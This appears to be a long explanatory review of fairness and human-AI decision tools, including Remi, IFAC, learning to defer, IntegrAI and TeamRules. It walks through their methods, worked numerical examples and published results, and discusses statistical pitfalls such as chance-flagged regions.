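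Other programs were easier. A simple program for predicting reoffending treated 206 of 6,908 people differently according to their sex. A single rule, covering people aged 20 or under with no more than three prior offences, blocked every unfair decision and no harmless ones. A judge could easily remember it. In a supposedly repaired version of a hiring program, Remi found 582 unfair decisions. Its rules blocked all of them, along with five harmless ones.

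### Random outcomes and neural networks

Remi did much worse on a program that scores people's risk of reoffending, with age as the protected attribute. Unfair decisions fell from 3,286 to 1,338, but the rules also blocked 1,567 harmless decisions. This program's decisions are partly random, so two people in a pair may get different outcomes by chance, which no rule can predict.

A rival tool called AFT did better on this program. AFT also uses a decision tree, but trains it on the program's ordinary decisions instead of on pairs. Its rules covered 90% of the unfair cases, compared with Remi's 54%, and had an average confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.77. The two coverage percentages are for different sets of people, because AFT generates its own random inputs, some of them unrealistic. Akash and colleagues also give two different counts of the unfair cases AFT found, about 1,180 and 1,843,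 but give 1,732 for Remi both times.

AFT found no unfair cases in the three hiring programs. But the researchers stopped it after one round, and it normally runs for several, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

Akash and colleagues then tested Remi on 20 neural networks. Twelve predicted income from census data, and eight predicted whether a bank's customers would open a savings deposit. An existing testing tool, Themis, supplied the unfair pairs. Remi's rules reduced unfair decisions by roughly 40% to 70%, with the larger reductions on the bank data. On the first census network, the rules cut unfair decisions from 7,173 to 4,111 but also blocked 1,323 harmless decisions, or one for every 2.3 unfair decisions prevented. On most of the census networks, they blocked between 1,100 and 3,000 harmless decisions.

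Two other testing tools generated many more unfair pairs, and with those pairs the reductions ranged from 71% to 95%. These percentages were higher mainly because the starting counts were higher. On the first census network, between 4,100 and 4,300 unfair decisions remained whichever tool supplied the pairs.

The usual alternative is to retrain the network on the unfair pairs so that it learns to treat both people alike. Retraining on pairs from Themis often made the network less fair. On the first census network, for example, unfair decisions rose from 7,173 to 7,571. Remi avoids this risk because it leaves the network unchanged.

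However, the rules for the census networks are of little use to a person. Each network needed more than 400 rules, which averaged 14 to 19 conditions each. No loan officer could learn such a list in advance, and even a single rule would be a confusing explanation for a flag. Showing the reviewer the counterfactual and the two outcomes side by side would probably be more helpful.

### Who would she have been as a man?

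Results from tests that use invented people depend on how realistic those people are. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) warn in *Cross-model Fairness* that a "counterfactual individual" may be ill-defined. Changing only a person's ethnicity may produce someone unrealistic, because ethnicity influences many other traits.

The hiring example is simulated, so we know that ethnicity adds exactly 5 to an applicant's college rank. A lender has no such formula. If its model uses job titles but not sex, changing only the sex on an application will never change the outcome, so every pair will look fair. If the software also changes the job title, someone has to decide what job the woman would have had as a man. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pairs for the neural networks may be invalid because nobody fully knows how the attributes affect one another.

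Remi also can't learn about regions that the testing tool never reached. If the tool finds no unfair pairs, Remi has nothing to learn from, but the model may still be unfair.

### Selective lift finds groups at risk

IFAC, short for "Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier", checks whether a person belongs to a group that the model seems to treat unfairly. If so, it compares that person with similar real people.

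The group check uses *association rules*, which link a set of facts to a prediction. An example is "female, works in sales, aged 60 to 69 → low income". The rule's *support* is the share of all cases that fit both sides, and its confidence is the share of people fitting the left side who get that prediction. High confidence alone doesn't indicate unfairness, since the model might predict a low income for almost everyone of that age in sales. IFAC therefore calculates the *selective lift*:

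slift = conf(L and S → Y) − conf(L and not S → Y)

Here S is the protected part of the description (female), L is the rest (sales, aged 60 to 69) and Y is the prediction (low income). In this example from Lenders and colleagues, the model predicted a low income for 90% of the women and 40% of the men in this age group who work in sales, so the selective lift is 0.50.

A rule counts as a sign of discrimination only if its confidence is at least 85%, the difference between the two rates is statistically significant, and the comparison group gets the opposite prediction more often than not. A rule for a group with a low-income rate of 90% therefore qualifies if the comparison rate is 40%, but not if it is 55%, even though a gap of 35 percentage points may well be unfair.

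IFAC searches for rules separately in each race, each sex and each combination of the two. It can therefore find problems that the largest groups could otherwise obscure, such as one that affects only black women. IFAC also looks for rules that favour a reference group the user chooses, which is white men for the income data.

### Situation testing compares individuals

A rule about women in sales covers people with very different qualifications and working hours. *Situation testing* takes these into account. For each person who fits a rule, IFAC finds the k most similar white men in the training data and the k most similar people from all other groups. It then compares how many in each set had a high income:

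d = (share of the white men with a high income) − (share of the others with a high income)

If d is above a threshold, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. For one woman in her sixties who worked in sales, two-thirds of the similar white men had a high income and none of the similar people from other groups did. Her d was 0.67, so IFAC treated her low-income prediction as unfair.

In the main experiments, k was 10 and the threshold was 0.3. A prediction therefore fails if the ten white men include at least four more people with high incomes than the ten others do. With so few people, this can happen by chance. If half of the people in both populations had high incomes, about 6% of such comparisons would exceed the threshold. IFAC's interface uses five neighbours and a threshold of 0.2, which would raise the figure to 17%. IFAC tests its group rules for statistical significance but not these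 individual comparisons.

### Keep, withhold or reverse

IFAC combines the result of the fairness checks with the model's confidence:

| | Model is confident | Model is not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction passes as fair | Give the prediction | Withhold it |
| Prediction fails as unfair | Withhold it | Reverse it |

Each row has its own confidence threshold. To set them, the user chooses the coverage c and a fairness weight w, the largest share of withheld predictions that can go to unfair cases. IFAC then works out quotas on N held-out cases, of which Nᵤ have unfair predictions. With 1,000 cases, a coverage of 0.8, a weight of 0.9 and 150 unfair predictions, the quotas are

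withheld in total = (1 − c) × N = 0.2 × 1,000 = 200

withheld as unfair = the smaller of w × 200 and Nᵤ = the smaller of 180 and 150 = 150

withheld as uncertain = 200 − 150 = 50

IFAC can therefore withhold all 150 unfair predictions. It sets the other threshold so that the 50 least confident fair predictions fall below it.

If 250 predictions had failed the fairness checks, IFAC could have withheld only 180 of them. It would have withheld the most confident ones and reversed the other 70, changing "low income" to "high income" or vice versa. Lenders and colleagues argue that reversing these predictions is safe because a prediction that is neither fair nor certain is probably wrong.

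### A smaller gap, partly at white men's expense

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on US census data with a coverage of 80% and a weight of 1. The table shows their results with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A false negative is a person with a high income for whom the model predicts a low one.

| | No abstention | Uncertainty only | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
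| False negative rate, white men | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| White women | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Black men | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Black women | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Men of other races | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Women of other races | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gap between highest and lowest (before rounding) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Withholding only uncertain predictions raised accuracy most, but it widened the gap between groups, which can happen when a model is already less accurate for some groups. IFAC lost three percentage points of accuracy but halved the gap to 0.2.

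About half of that improvement came from worse results for white men. Their false negative rate was 0.37 with IFAC, compared with 0.26 with uncertainty-only abstention, and was higher than with no abstention. IFAC's rules about favoured groups probably contribute, because they make it withhold or reverse some of white men's high-income predictions. The rates for white women and black women were 10 and 18 points lower than with uncertainty-only abstention, but the figures for black men and women are imprecise, with standard errors of around 10 points.

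The gap also shrank with other base models, from 0.50 to 0.25 with a neural network and from 0.65 to 0.29 with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. On data about reoffending, IFAC reduced the gap between races only slightly with a random forest, from 0.13 to 0.10, and left it at 0.14 with XGBoost.

Lenders and colleagues suggest that the individual check was too strict for the reoffending data. When they lowered its threshold to 0, so that fitting a group rule was enough for a prediction to fail, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across races. The group rules therefore closed the gap, while the individual comparisons mostly limited how many predictions IFAC could act on.

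All these rates leave out the fifth of cases that IFAC withholds. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that abstention means some people's decisions are made with AI assistance and others' without it. If reviewers are biased, moving more women's cases to them could make the whole process less fair, even if the model's remaining predictions look better.

### What the reviewer sees

In *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti present a prototype interface for IFAC that lists the groups at risk and lets the user select one to see the people in it. One group is white women with an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) who work more than 50 hours a week. The model predicted a low income for all of them. The selective lift is 0.68, which means the model predicted a low income for only 32% of the comparison group.

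The test data contained four such women, and the model's predictions for all four failed the individual check. IFAC withheld three of them. It reversed the fourth, because the model gave its low-income prediction a probability of only 0.52.

One of the women whose prediction IFAC withheld is a married medical services worker in her fifties. Her d is 0.8, so at least four of the five most similar white men had high incomes. The interface lists these men and the five most similar people from other groups, and marks in orange every fact that differs from hers. Some of the men differ from her in age, occupation or type of employer, and the reviewer has to decide whether these differences justify a higher income. The reviewer might want to know her exact job, since doctors and receptionists both work in medical services.

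Lenders and colleagues give two more examples in their original paper, both black women in their thirties who work in management. Most of the white men similar to the first woman have more education and work longer hours. She works part-time, so a reviewer might reasonably accept the low-income prediction. The white men similar to the second woman match her in education, hours and other respects, so the reviewer has a good reason to override her low-income prediction. The same group rule flagged both women, so the reviewer needs the list of neighbours to see which prediction to doubt.

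### When neighbours mislead

Situation testing relies on the neighbours' recorded outcomes, which may reflect discrimination. If black women in management earn less because employers treat them unfairly, a low-income prediction can be accurate and still fail the test. Whether to change the prediction depends on how it will be used. A lender checking whether an applicant can afford her repayments needs to know what she actually earns, but an employer that uses the model to set salaries would repeat the discrimination.

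The test can also miss unfairness that comes from the model. Among the lender's self-employed applicants, 60% of each sex would repay, but nearly all of those wrongly refused are women. If a refused woman's neighbours are typical, six of the ten most similar men and six of the ten most similar women repaid. Her d is 0, so IFAC would accept her refusal as fair.

Comparing the *predictions* for the neighbours would help. The model approves these men about 14 percentage points more often than the women, so d would be about 0.14, which is still below the threshold of 0.3. Remi compares predictions, so it could find this unfairness if the model uses the applicant's sex.

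Choosing neighbours can be as hard as inventing a counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) call the standard comparison idealised because a protected attribute can affect facts that seem neutral. Suppose a woman has a two-year gap in her employment that she wouldn't have had as a man. Standard situation testing compares her with men who also have a two-year gap, so it may show no difference in how the lender treats them.

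Alvarez and Ruggieri use a model of cause and effect to estimate what her record would look like if she were a man. The software infers what it can from her actual record, changes her sex and recalculates the facts that depend on it. It then finds men whose records resemble this counterfactual one and compares their outcomes with those of women who resemble her. The method combines Remi's use of an invented person with IFAC's use of real people, but someone still has to specify the causes and effects.

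In the later *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), the user also sets a level of statistical significance that the difference must reach. This partly protects against chance differences among a few neighbours.

### Reversing predictions without review

IFAC reverses some predictions before any person has considered them, and the argument that the original predictions are probably wrong is weak. The model gave the woman whose prediction IFAC reversed a 0.52 probability of having a low income. If the model is well calibrated, reversing 100 such predictions would increase the number of errors from about 48 to about 52. When IFAC can withhold only a few cases, it also has to reverse predictions that the model is more confident about.

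In the experiments, IFAC with a weight of 0.25 reversed most of the unfair predictions, and accuracy fell. The gap between the groups' rates of high-income predictions narrowed, but a user who looked only at that gap would not notice the extra errors.

Reversals also don't fit well with the purpose of a flag, which is to warn the person making the decision. The prototype's interface highlights a reversed prediction in red but doesn't let the user change IFAC's decisions. A lender could avoid the problem by sending reversed cases to a reviewer as well. In the example with 250 unfair predictions, this would add 70 cases to the 200 withheld and reduce coverage from 80% to 73%.

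*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes another reason to abstain. It describes a classifier that makes no prediction when the data on a subgroup contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers, instead of giving the opposite answer. This rule doesn't depend on a confidence threshold.

### Do people decide more fairly?

No published study has tested Remi or IFAC with reviewers. Lenders and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Research on similar explanations gives some idea of what such studies might find.

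Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explaining a model's predictions tends to make people agree more with its biases. When the bias was indirect, meaning that the model relied on a fact related to the protected attribute, telling people about it helped them recognise unfairness more often and make fairer decisions. This suggests that a reviewer should learn why a prediction may be unfair, as IFAC's interface allows, and not just which facts led to it.

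Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers made up both the recommendations, which were right half the time, and the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the difference in a participant's accuracy between groups of candidates shrank:

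| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap between men and women | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap between ethnic groups | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The last row is calculated for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. With eight decisions, this person judges only four men and four women, so one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points. More decisions make the gap smaller even if nothing else changes. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers wouldn't affect their results. But the gaps they observed follow the pattern expected from luck, so the study provides little evidence that the charts made people fairer.

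ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes more encouraging results from a study of loan decisions. Evaluators who saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation were better at choosing when to overrule it, though they did not disagree with it much more often. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky loans.

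Reviewers also have to understand the comparisons. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed how often similar candidates got the same job suggestions, and how often a suggestion would change if a candidate's sex or another sensitive attribute were different. These measures resemble situation testing and Remi's pairs.

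Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Yet the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43%, and people with higher scores were no better at naming the group. Those who spent longer on the task did better. Participants familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard well, but familiarity had little connection with test scores.

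A reviewer using IFAC must judge whether ten neighbours are really comparable to one applicant, which is harder than naming the group with the worst figures. A reviewer who misunderstands the comparison could confidently override a sound prediction. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short comprehension questions to such tools and offering an explanation to anyone who gets them wrong.

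## Finding where a person should not follow the AI

Like abstaining, a warning can add errors if the loan officer does worse than the model in that region. Its value also depends on how often the officer follows the model there now. Suppose the lender compares four groups of applicants:

| Applicants | Model right | Officer right alone | Officer follows the model | Right now | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
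| Credit newcomers | 60% | 55% | always | 60% | follow (60%) |
| Farmers | 65% | 85% | never | 85% | ignore (85%) |
| Seasonal workers | 80% | 90% | always | 80% | ignore (90%) |
| Salaried, long credit history | 97% | 89% | half the time | 93% | follow (97%) |

A warning helps only for seasonal workers, even though the model is right about 80% of them. A search for model errors would rank newcomers and farmers highest, but accuracy would fall by five points if officers obeyed a warning about newcomers, and a warning about farmers would change nothing because officers already ignore the model there. For salaried applicants, officers need encouragement to follow the model more often.

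Following the AI too rarely can do more harm than following it too often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), proposed training a model for the joint result of model and person, which they called *learning to defer*. For each case i, the model makes a prediction mᵢ and also decides whether to pass the case on. If it passes (sᵢ = 1), the person's decision dᵢ counts. Training minimises

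Σ [ (1 − sᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ × ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ) ]

where ℓ is the loss and yᵢ the true outcome. An ordinary abstaining model has a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss, ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ). Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true. With a penalty of 0.3, an ordinary abstaining model would withhold its predictions for newcomers and farmers, where its error rates are 40% and 35%. A deferring model would keep the newcomers, because the officers do even worse, and pass on the farmers and the seasonal workers.

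Madras and colleagues give a medical example. A model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but it should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. It should also make the prediction for patients from a group that the doctor is biased against, if the model is less biased.

The simplest version sets two cut-offs on an existing model's score and passes every case in between to the human decision maker. It uses only the score, so it can't account for an officer who judges farmers well but newcomers badly. A fuller version trains a neural network that uses all the facts of the case to produce both the prediction and the probability of passing.

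The researchers tested both versions on records of reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision makers. Each decision maker was a second classifier with one extra piece of information, such as a patient's main condition. The researchers deliberately biased some of them and randomly reversed 30% of others' decisions on certain subgroups. Deferring made the combined system more accurate or fairer even when the decision makers were flawed in these ways, but real people's errors may be harder to predict.

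### Why deferral is hard to explain

The network that decides whether to hand a case over to a person combines all the recorded facts and doesn't produce a list of regions. An officer could see that it had handed over a particular farmer's case but couldn't learn a general lesson from that. Mozannar and colleagues note that they could have used learning to defer if accuracy had been their only aim, but they wanted rules people could understand.

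Deferral rules also face practical objections. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* points out that the law may not allow a machine to make the final decision. A doctor may also be less accurate when the ward is busy, or may know something about the patient that the model doesn't. A deferral rule trained on last year's data can't adapt to this the way a person who makes every decision can.

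*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model that can defer and explain why.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a coarser scheme that would be easier to follow. It divides hospital patients into groups whose members an algorithm can't tell apart. For each group, the hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the physician decide. One policy automatically admits the group with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leaves the rest to the physicians. It gives exactly the same true and false positive rates as the physicians alone, because they already admit everyone in that group.

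### Choosing examples that correct a habit

The 2021 work on teaching by example reverses learning to defer. The person decides when to use the AI, and an algorithm chooses what to teach them. The algorithm relies on a model of how people learn, which assumes that a person starts with some habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. After studying an example, the person applies its lesson to every case similar enough to fall within a certain radius of it. If several lessons apply, the person takes a vote weighted by similarity. If none apply, the person keeps to the old habit.

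The algorithm can therefore simulate how many errors a person would make after seeing any set of examples. It starts with no examples, tries each available case with each possible radius, and adds the combination that reduces errors most. It then repeats this to add another example. A stricter version accepts a radius only if every case inside it has the same best choice, either using the AI or not.

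With this restriction, the researchers prove that

errors with the chosen examples ≤ 0.63 × errors with the best possible examples + 0.37 × errors with no teaching

If the person would make 300 errors without teaching and 200 after seeing the best possible set of examples, they would make at most 237 after seeing the algorithm's set. This guarantee holds only if people generalise from the examples as they do in the model.

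To show people how far a lesson extends, the teaching includes two cases, one just inside the lesson's boundary and one just outside, where the opposite choice is best. Participants then wrote the lesson in their own words, and about half got it right.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on simulated people with bad habits, measuring how far their accuracy fell below that of always choosing correctly between the person and the AI. With 30 lessons, the gap was 6.4 points when the algorithm knew everything about the person and 6.9 when it didn't know their habit. It rose to 13.5 when the algorithm didn't know where the person tended to make mistakes. Knowing the habit probably mattered little because 30 lessons covered most cases and replaced the habit. With only a few lessons, it should matter more.

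### IntegrAI measures the gain from changing a habit

IntegrAI, an algorithm by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), finds regions where the way people currently use the AI reduces accuracy, and describes those regions in words. It needs the correct answers, the AI's answers and two records of human behaviour. The first is people's answers without the AI, which show where they are right on their own. The second is whether they press "Use AI" on each case when they work with the AI before any training. For one task, 25 participants judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light.

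The gain from a rule in region N is the number of errors it would remove:

G(N) = Σ [ loss with the present habit − loss with the rule ]

with the sum over the cases in N. A rule can be "ignore the AI" or "use the AI's answer". If each error costs 1, the possible gains on a single case are:

| Present habit | AI | Person alone | Gain from "ignore" | Gain from "use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI | wrong | right | +1 | 0 |
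| Uses the AI | right | wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores the AI | right | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Ignores the AI | wrong | right | 0 | −1 |

If both are right or both are wrong, the gain is 0. A region where the AI is always wrong therefore has no gain if people already ignore the AI there, as with the farmers in the lender's table.

### How IntegrAI finds its regions

IntegrAI represents each case by its embedding, e, joined to the AI's advice, a. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a set of weights w that stretch or shrink each dimension. A case belongs to the region if

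‖ w ∘ ( (e, a) − c ) ‖ < γ

where ∘ means multiplying number by number and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, for darkness and rain, and ignore the advice for now. The centre is (0.8, 0.5), the weights are (3, 0.2) and the radius is 1. A dark, dry scene at (0.9, 0) has a weighted distance of 0.32, so it is inside. A bright scene at (0.3, 0.5) has a distance of 1.5 and is outside, although its rain value matches exactly. The low weight on rain makes this a region of night scenes in almost any weather. Because the advice is part of the position, a region can also be limited to cases where the AI's answer is "no traffic light".

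Each region must meet three conditions to be worth teaching. Its share of the cases must fall within a set range, such as 1% to 20%. A set proportion of its cases, such as 80%, must have the same best choice. The region must also produce a minimum gain.

The search adds one region per round. A sharp boundary gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so IntegrAI replaces it with a steep curve from 0 to 1 and turns most of the limits into penalties. It tries 100 typical cases as starting centres, takes the most promising one and adjusts the centre, weights and radius to raise the gain. It does this once for "ignore" and once for "use", and keeps the better result if the gain is large enough.

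IntegrAI then recalculates the gains as if people already followed the new rule. Another region covering the same cases would now add little, so the next round finds a region covering other cases. Where regions overlap, people follow the majority recommendation. Outside all the regions, they keep their existing habit.

### Describing a highway at night

A language model then describes each region, using a short text about each case, such as a photograph's caption. IntegrAI gives the model 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and prompts it to describe what sets the first group apart. IntegrAI then embeds the description in the same space as the cases and finds two counterexamples: the outside case most similar to the description and the inside case least similar to it. It gives these to the language model too, which writes a new description.

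In Mozannar and colleagues' example, the region contains photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather but not the absence of cars, because the captions mention cars only when they are present. The search for counterexamples then found a photograph of a busy city street at night, which was outside the region. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway. *ProbeLLM* similarly pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the nearest questions that the model answered correctly.

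To test this step, the researchers had the method describe, in one word, sets of photographs that shared one object. For apples, it produced "fruit" when given only examples from inside the set and "apple" when also given some from outside. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the average score was 65 without outside examples, 67 with them and 68 after ten rounds of counterexamples. The standard errors were about 3 points, so these improvements could be due to chance. Two simpler methods scored 40 and 44.

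### Fewer errors but a poor match with planted regions

Mozannar and colleagues also calculated how many errors a team would make on new cases if it followed ten regions from each method exactly. For methods that don't produce recommendations, they worked out the best choice in each region from the data. The table shows error rates in percent:

| Method | Traffic lights | Exam questions | Sentiment | Everyday photographs |
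|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8 | 45.3 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| Domino | 18.9 | 48.1 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Simple clustering | 19.0 | 45.3 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| 2021 teaching algorithm | 18.9 | 46.1 | 20.0 | 23.8 |

IntegrAI did best on the driving data, tied with simple clustering on exam questions, and was slightly behind on sentiment. Its lead over Domino on everyday photographs was too small to mean much.

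This test left out the most distinctive part of the method, its use of people's recorded habits. The researchers instead assumed that people used the AI at random half the time. Under this assumption, the expected gain from a rule is half the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI. The results therefore show that IntegrAI can find where the person or the AI is more accurate, but not that it can find and correct real habits. The researchers also switched off the requirement that most cases in a region share the same best choice.

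In another test, they planted regions by simulating both the AI and the person. For example, the AI might be good at daytime scenes and bad at highways, while the person was good at night scenes and bad at city streets. They compared the regions each method found with the planted ones using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs of cases together. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the driving data, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.11 for Domino. Domino therefore did slightly better on the driving data, where IntegrAI had reduced errors most.

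A method's regions can lead to good decisions even if they match the true regions poorly. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into four planted regions of 250, and people should ignore the AI in two of them and use it in the other two. A method returns ten regions of 100 photographs. Five contain 50 photographs from each "ignore" region, and the other five contain 50 from each "use" region. Every recommendation is right, but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.16.

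Such mixing does no harm in software that shows a recommendation beside each case. It matters if people have to learn the regions, because a mixture of tunnels and snowy highways has no simple description. A score of 0.02 is also so close to chance that the regions in the driving data may not correspond to any real kind of scene.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* tests whether several methods, including IntegrAI, can describe known weak spots in language models. These weak spots are school subjects and mathematical skills that account for a sizeable share of a model's errors and in which it gets at least a third of questions wrong. IntegrAI's descriptions scored at most 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in five of seven basic comparisons, with scores as high as 4.47. The researchers had set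 IntegrAI to look only for model errors, so the results test its grouping and descriptions but not its use of people's habits.

### Where decision makers disagree with each other

IntegrAI combines the answers of many people, which can hide differences between them. Suppose the model is correct for 75% of a group of applicants. Half of the loan officers are correct for 95% of them, and the other half for 65%. Advising every officer to ignore the model because their average is 80% would leave the weaker half ten percentage points less accurate than if they followed it.

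Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, developed a way to find regions where the decision depends heavily on who makes it. Usually only one judge decides each case, and a single doctor may have treated only a few similar patients, so fitting a separate model to each person doesn't work well. Lim and colleagues' method fits one model, f(x), that predicts the average decision for cases with the same recorded facts. It then looks for a region S and a group of decision makers that maximise

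Q = average over the cases in S of ( y − f(x) ) × G

Here y is the decision, such as 1 for release on bail, and G is 1 if the person who made it belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Suppose two judges decide equal numbers of similar cases, and one releases 80% of defendants while the other releases 20%. The average decision is 0.5, so the lenient judge's decisions are on average 0.3 above it. If only that judge is in the group, Q is 0.15. If both judges release 50%, Q is 0.

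The algorithm starts with all the cases and puts every decision maker whose decisions are above the predicted average into the group. It then trains a model to predict where that group departs most from the average and keeps the top share of cases, ranked by predicted departure, as the region. It repeats both steps until the region stops changing. To choose the region's size, Lim and colleagues shuffle the decision makers' names and pick the size for which the real result stands out most from the shuffled ones.

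The researchers tested the method on 4,550 cases about reoffending, with simulated decision makers. Half of the decision makers were more likely to predict reoffending in a planted region of cases, such as people aged 35 or under charged with misdemeanours. The method still found the region when there were 87 decision makers with few cases each, while rival methods got worse.

In records of 3,576 people starting treatment for type 2 diabetes at 176 medical practices, the method found two groups whose treatment varied between practices. One group had reduced kidney function, a recognised reason for caution with the usual drug, metformin. The other had no obvious reason to avoid metformin, but some doctors prescribed it only 78% of the time. Among new patients, disagreement was nearly twice as high in these two groups together as in random sets of the same size (0.092 against 0.051).

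The method works without the correct answers, so it can't show which doctor is right. It also assumes that the records include everything that affects both who handles a case and what they decide.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Houston area and found that court records often leave out important facts. For example, in two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate released only one defendant without cash bail, because the other defendant's assault was more severe.

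Manchanda and colleagues had enough cases to fit small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions, then searched for short rules describing where two magistrates' trees disagree. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases. These are disagreements between models, since the two judges didn't decide the same cases. The researchers had also removed the roughly 18% of decisions that none of a magistrate's best trees could explain, which makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are. Still, a separate comparison of similar real cases found that magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but with each other's only about 55%.

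### Advice fitted to one person

If people differ this much, a warning that helps one may mislead another. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore learn a separate set of rules for each person. In their method, TeamRules, the person decides first and the AI then chooses whether to object. The expected loss from giving advice is

L = p × V(advice) + (1 − p) × V(own decision) + α

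where p is the chance that the person accepts the advice, V is the expected cost of a wrong decision and α is the cost of the time spent reconsidering. If the AI stays silent, the loss is just V(own decision).

Suppose the officer wants to approve a loan, and the AI's advice to refuse it has a 70% chance of being right. Count an error as a loss of 1 and set α to 0.1. If the officer accepts such advice half the time, the expected loss is 0.60 with advice and 0.70 without it, so the AI advises. If the officer accepts it only 10% of the time, the expected loss with advice rises to 0.76, so the AI gives none. TeamRules adapts to a person's habit of rejecting advice, whereas IntegrAI tries to change it. TeamRules also needs a trial period to record each person's decisions, confidence and responses to advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested it on real data with simulated human behaviour.

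Other recent work looks for ways that most people differ from the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people did well on questions they could answer with one direct search, while the AI was good at questions that required several steps. In a security task, people noticed social manipulation and the AI detected technical threats. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts such patterns into the instructions for a language model that sorts questions before anyone answers them. This model sends a question to a person only if it clearly matches a pattern where people without special expertise do better, and the AI answers the rest. The patterns describe regions in words from the start, but someone has to check them again whenever the AI changes, because a new model may no longer make the mistakes that people were catching.

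## Testing whether a flagged region is real

All the searches described so far look for regions where a model's record is bad, which can happen by chance. If the lender warns its officers about a region flagged only by chance, they will override sound predictions.

### How chance produces bad regions

In a standard test, a gap is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. A lender that tests 1,000 regions with no real gap can therefore expect about 50 false flags. A search can easily test more than 1,000 regions, as DivExplorer did on census data.

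Chance also exaggerates how bad the worst region is. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of being wrong about any applicant, and the lender divides its 10,000 held-out applications into 100 regions of 100. The average region will have about eight errors, but the worst will typically have 15 or 16. The lender would report an error rate of about 15% there, but the model would make only about eight errors on the next 100 applicants from that region, because the lender picked it for an error count that was high by chance. A flagged region that really is weak will usually look better on new data too, though still worse than average. Someone who browses through slices and remembers the most striking one has made the same kind of selection, usually without testing it afterwards.

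### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to search for regions in one half of the held-out data and test them on the other. In the example, each half has 50 applicants from each region. The worst region in the first half will have nine or ten errors, close to 20%. In the second half, the same region will have about four errors, which matches the true rate of 8%.

If the search on the first half of the data flags 20 regions, the test on the second half has to correct for only 20 tests, even if the search considered millions of rules. But splitting the data can't test a slice defined by the model's errors, such as collapsed lungs the model missed, because the model's error rate on that slice is 100% in any data.

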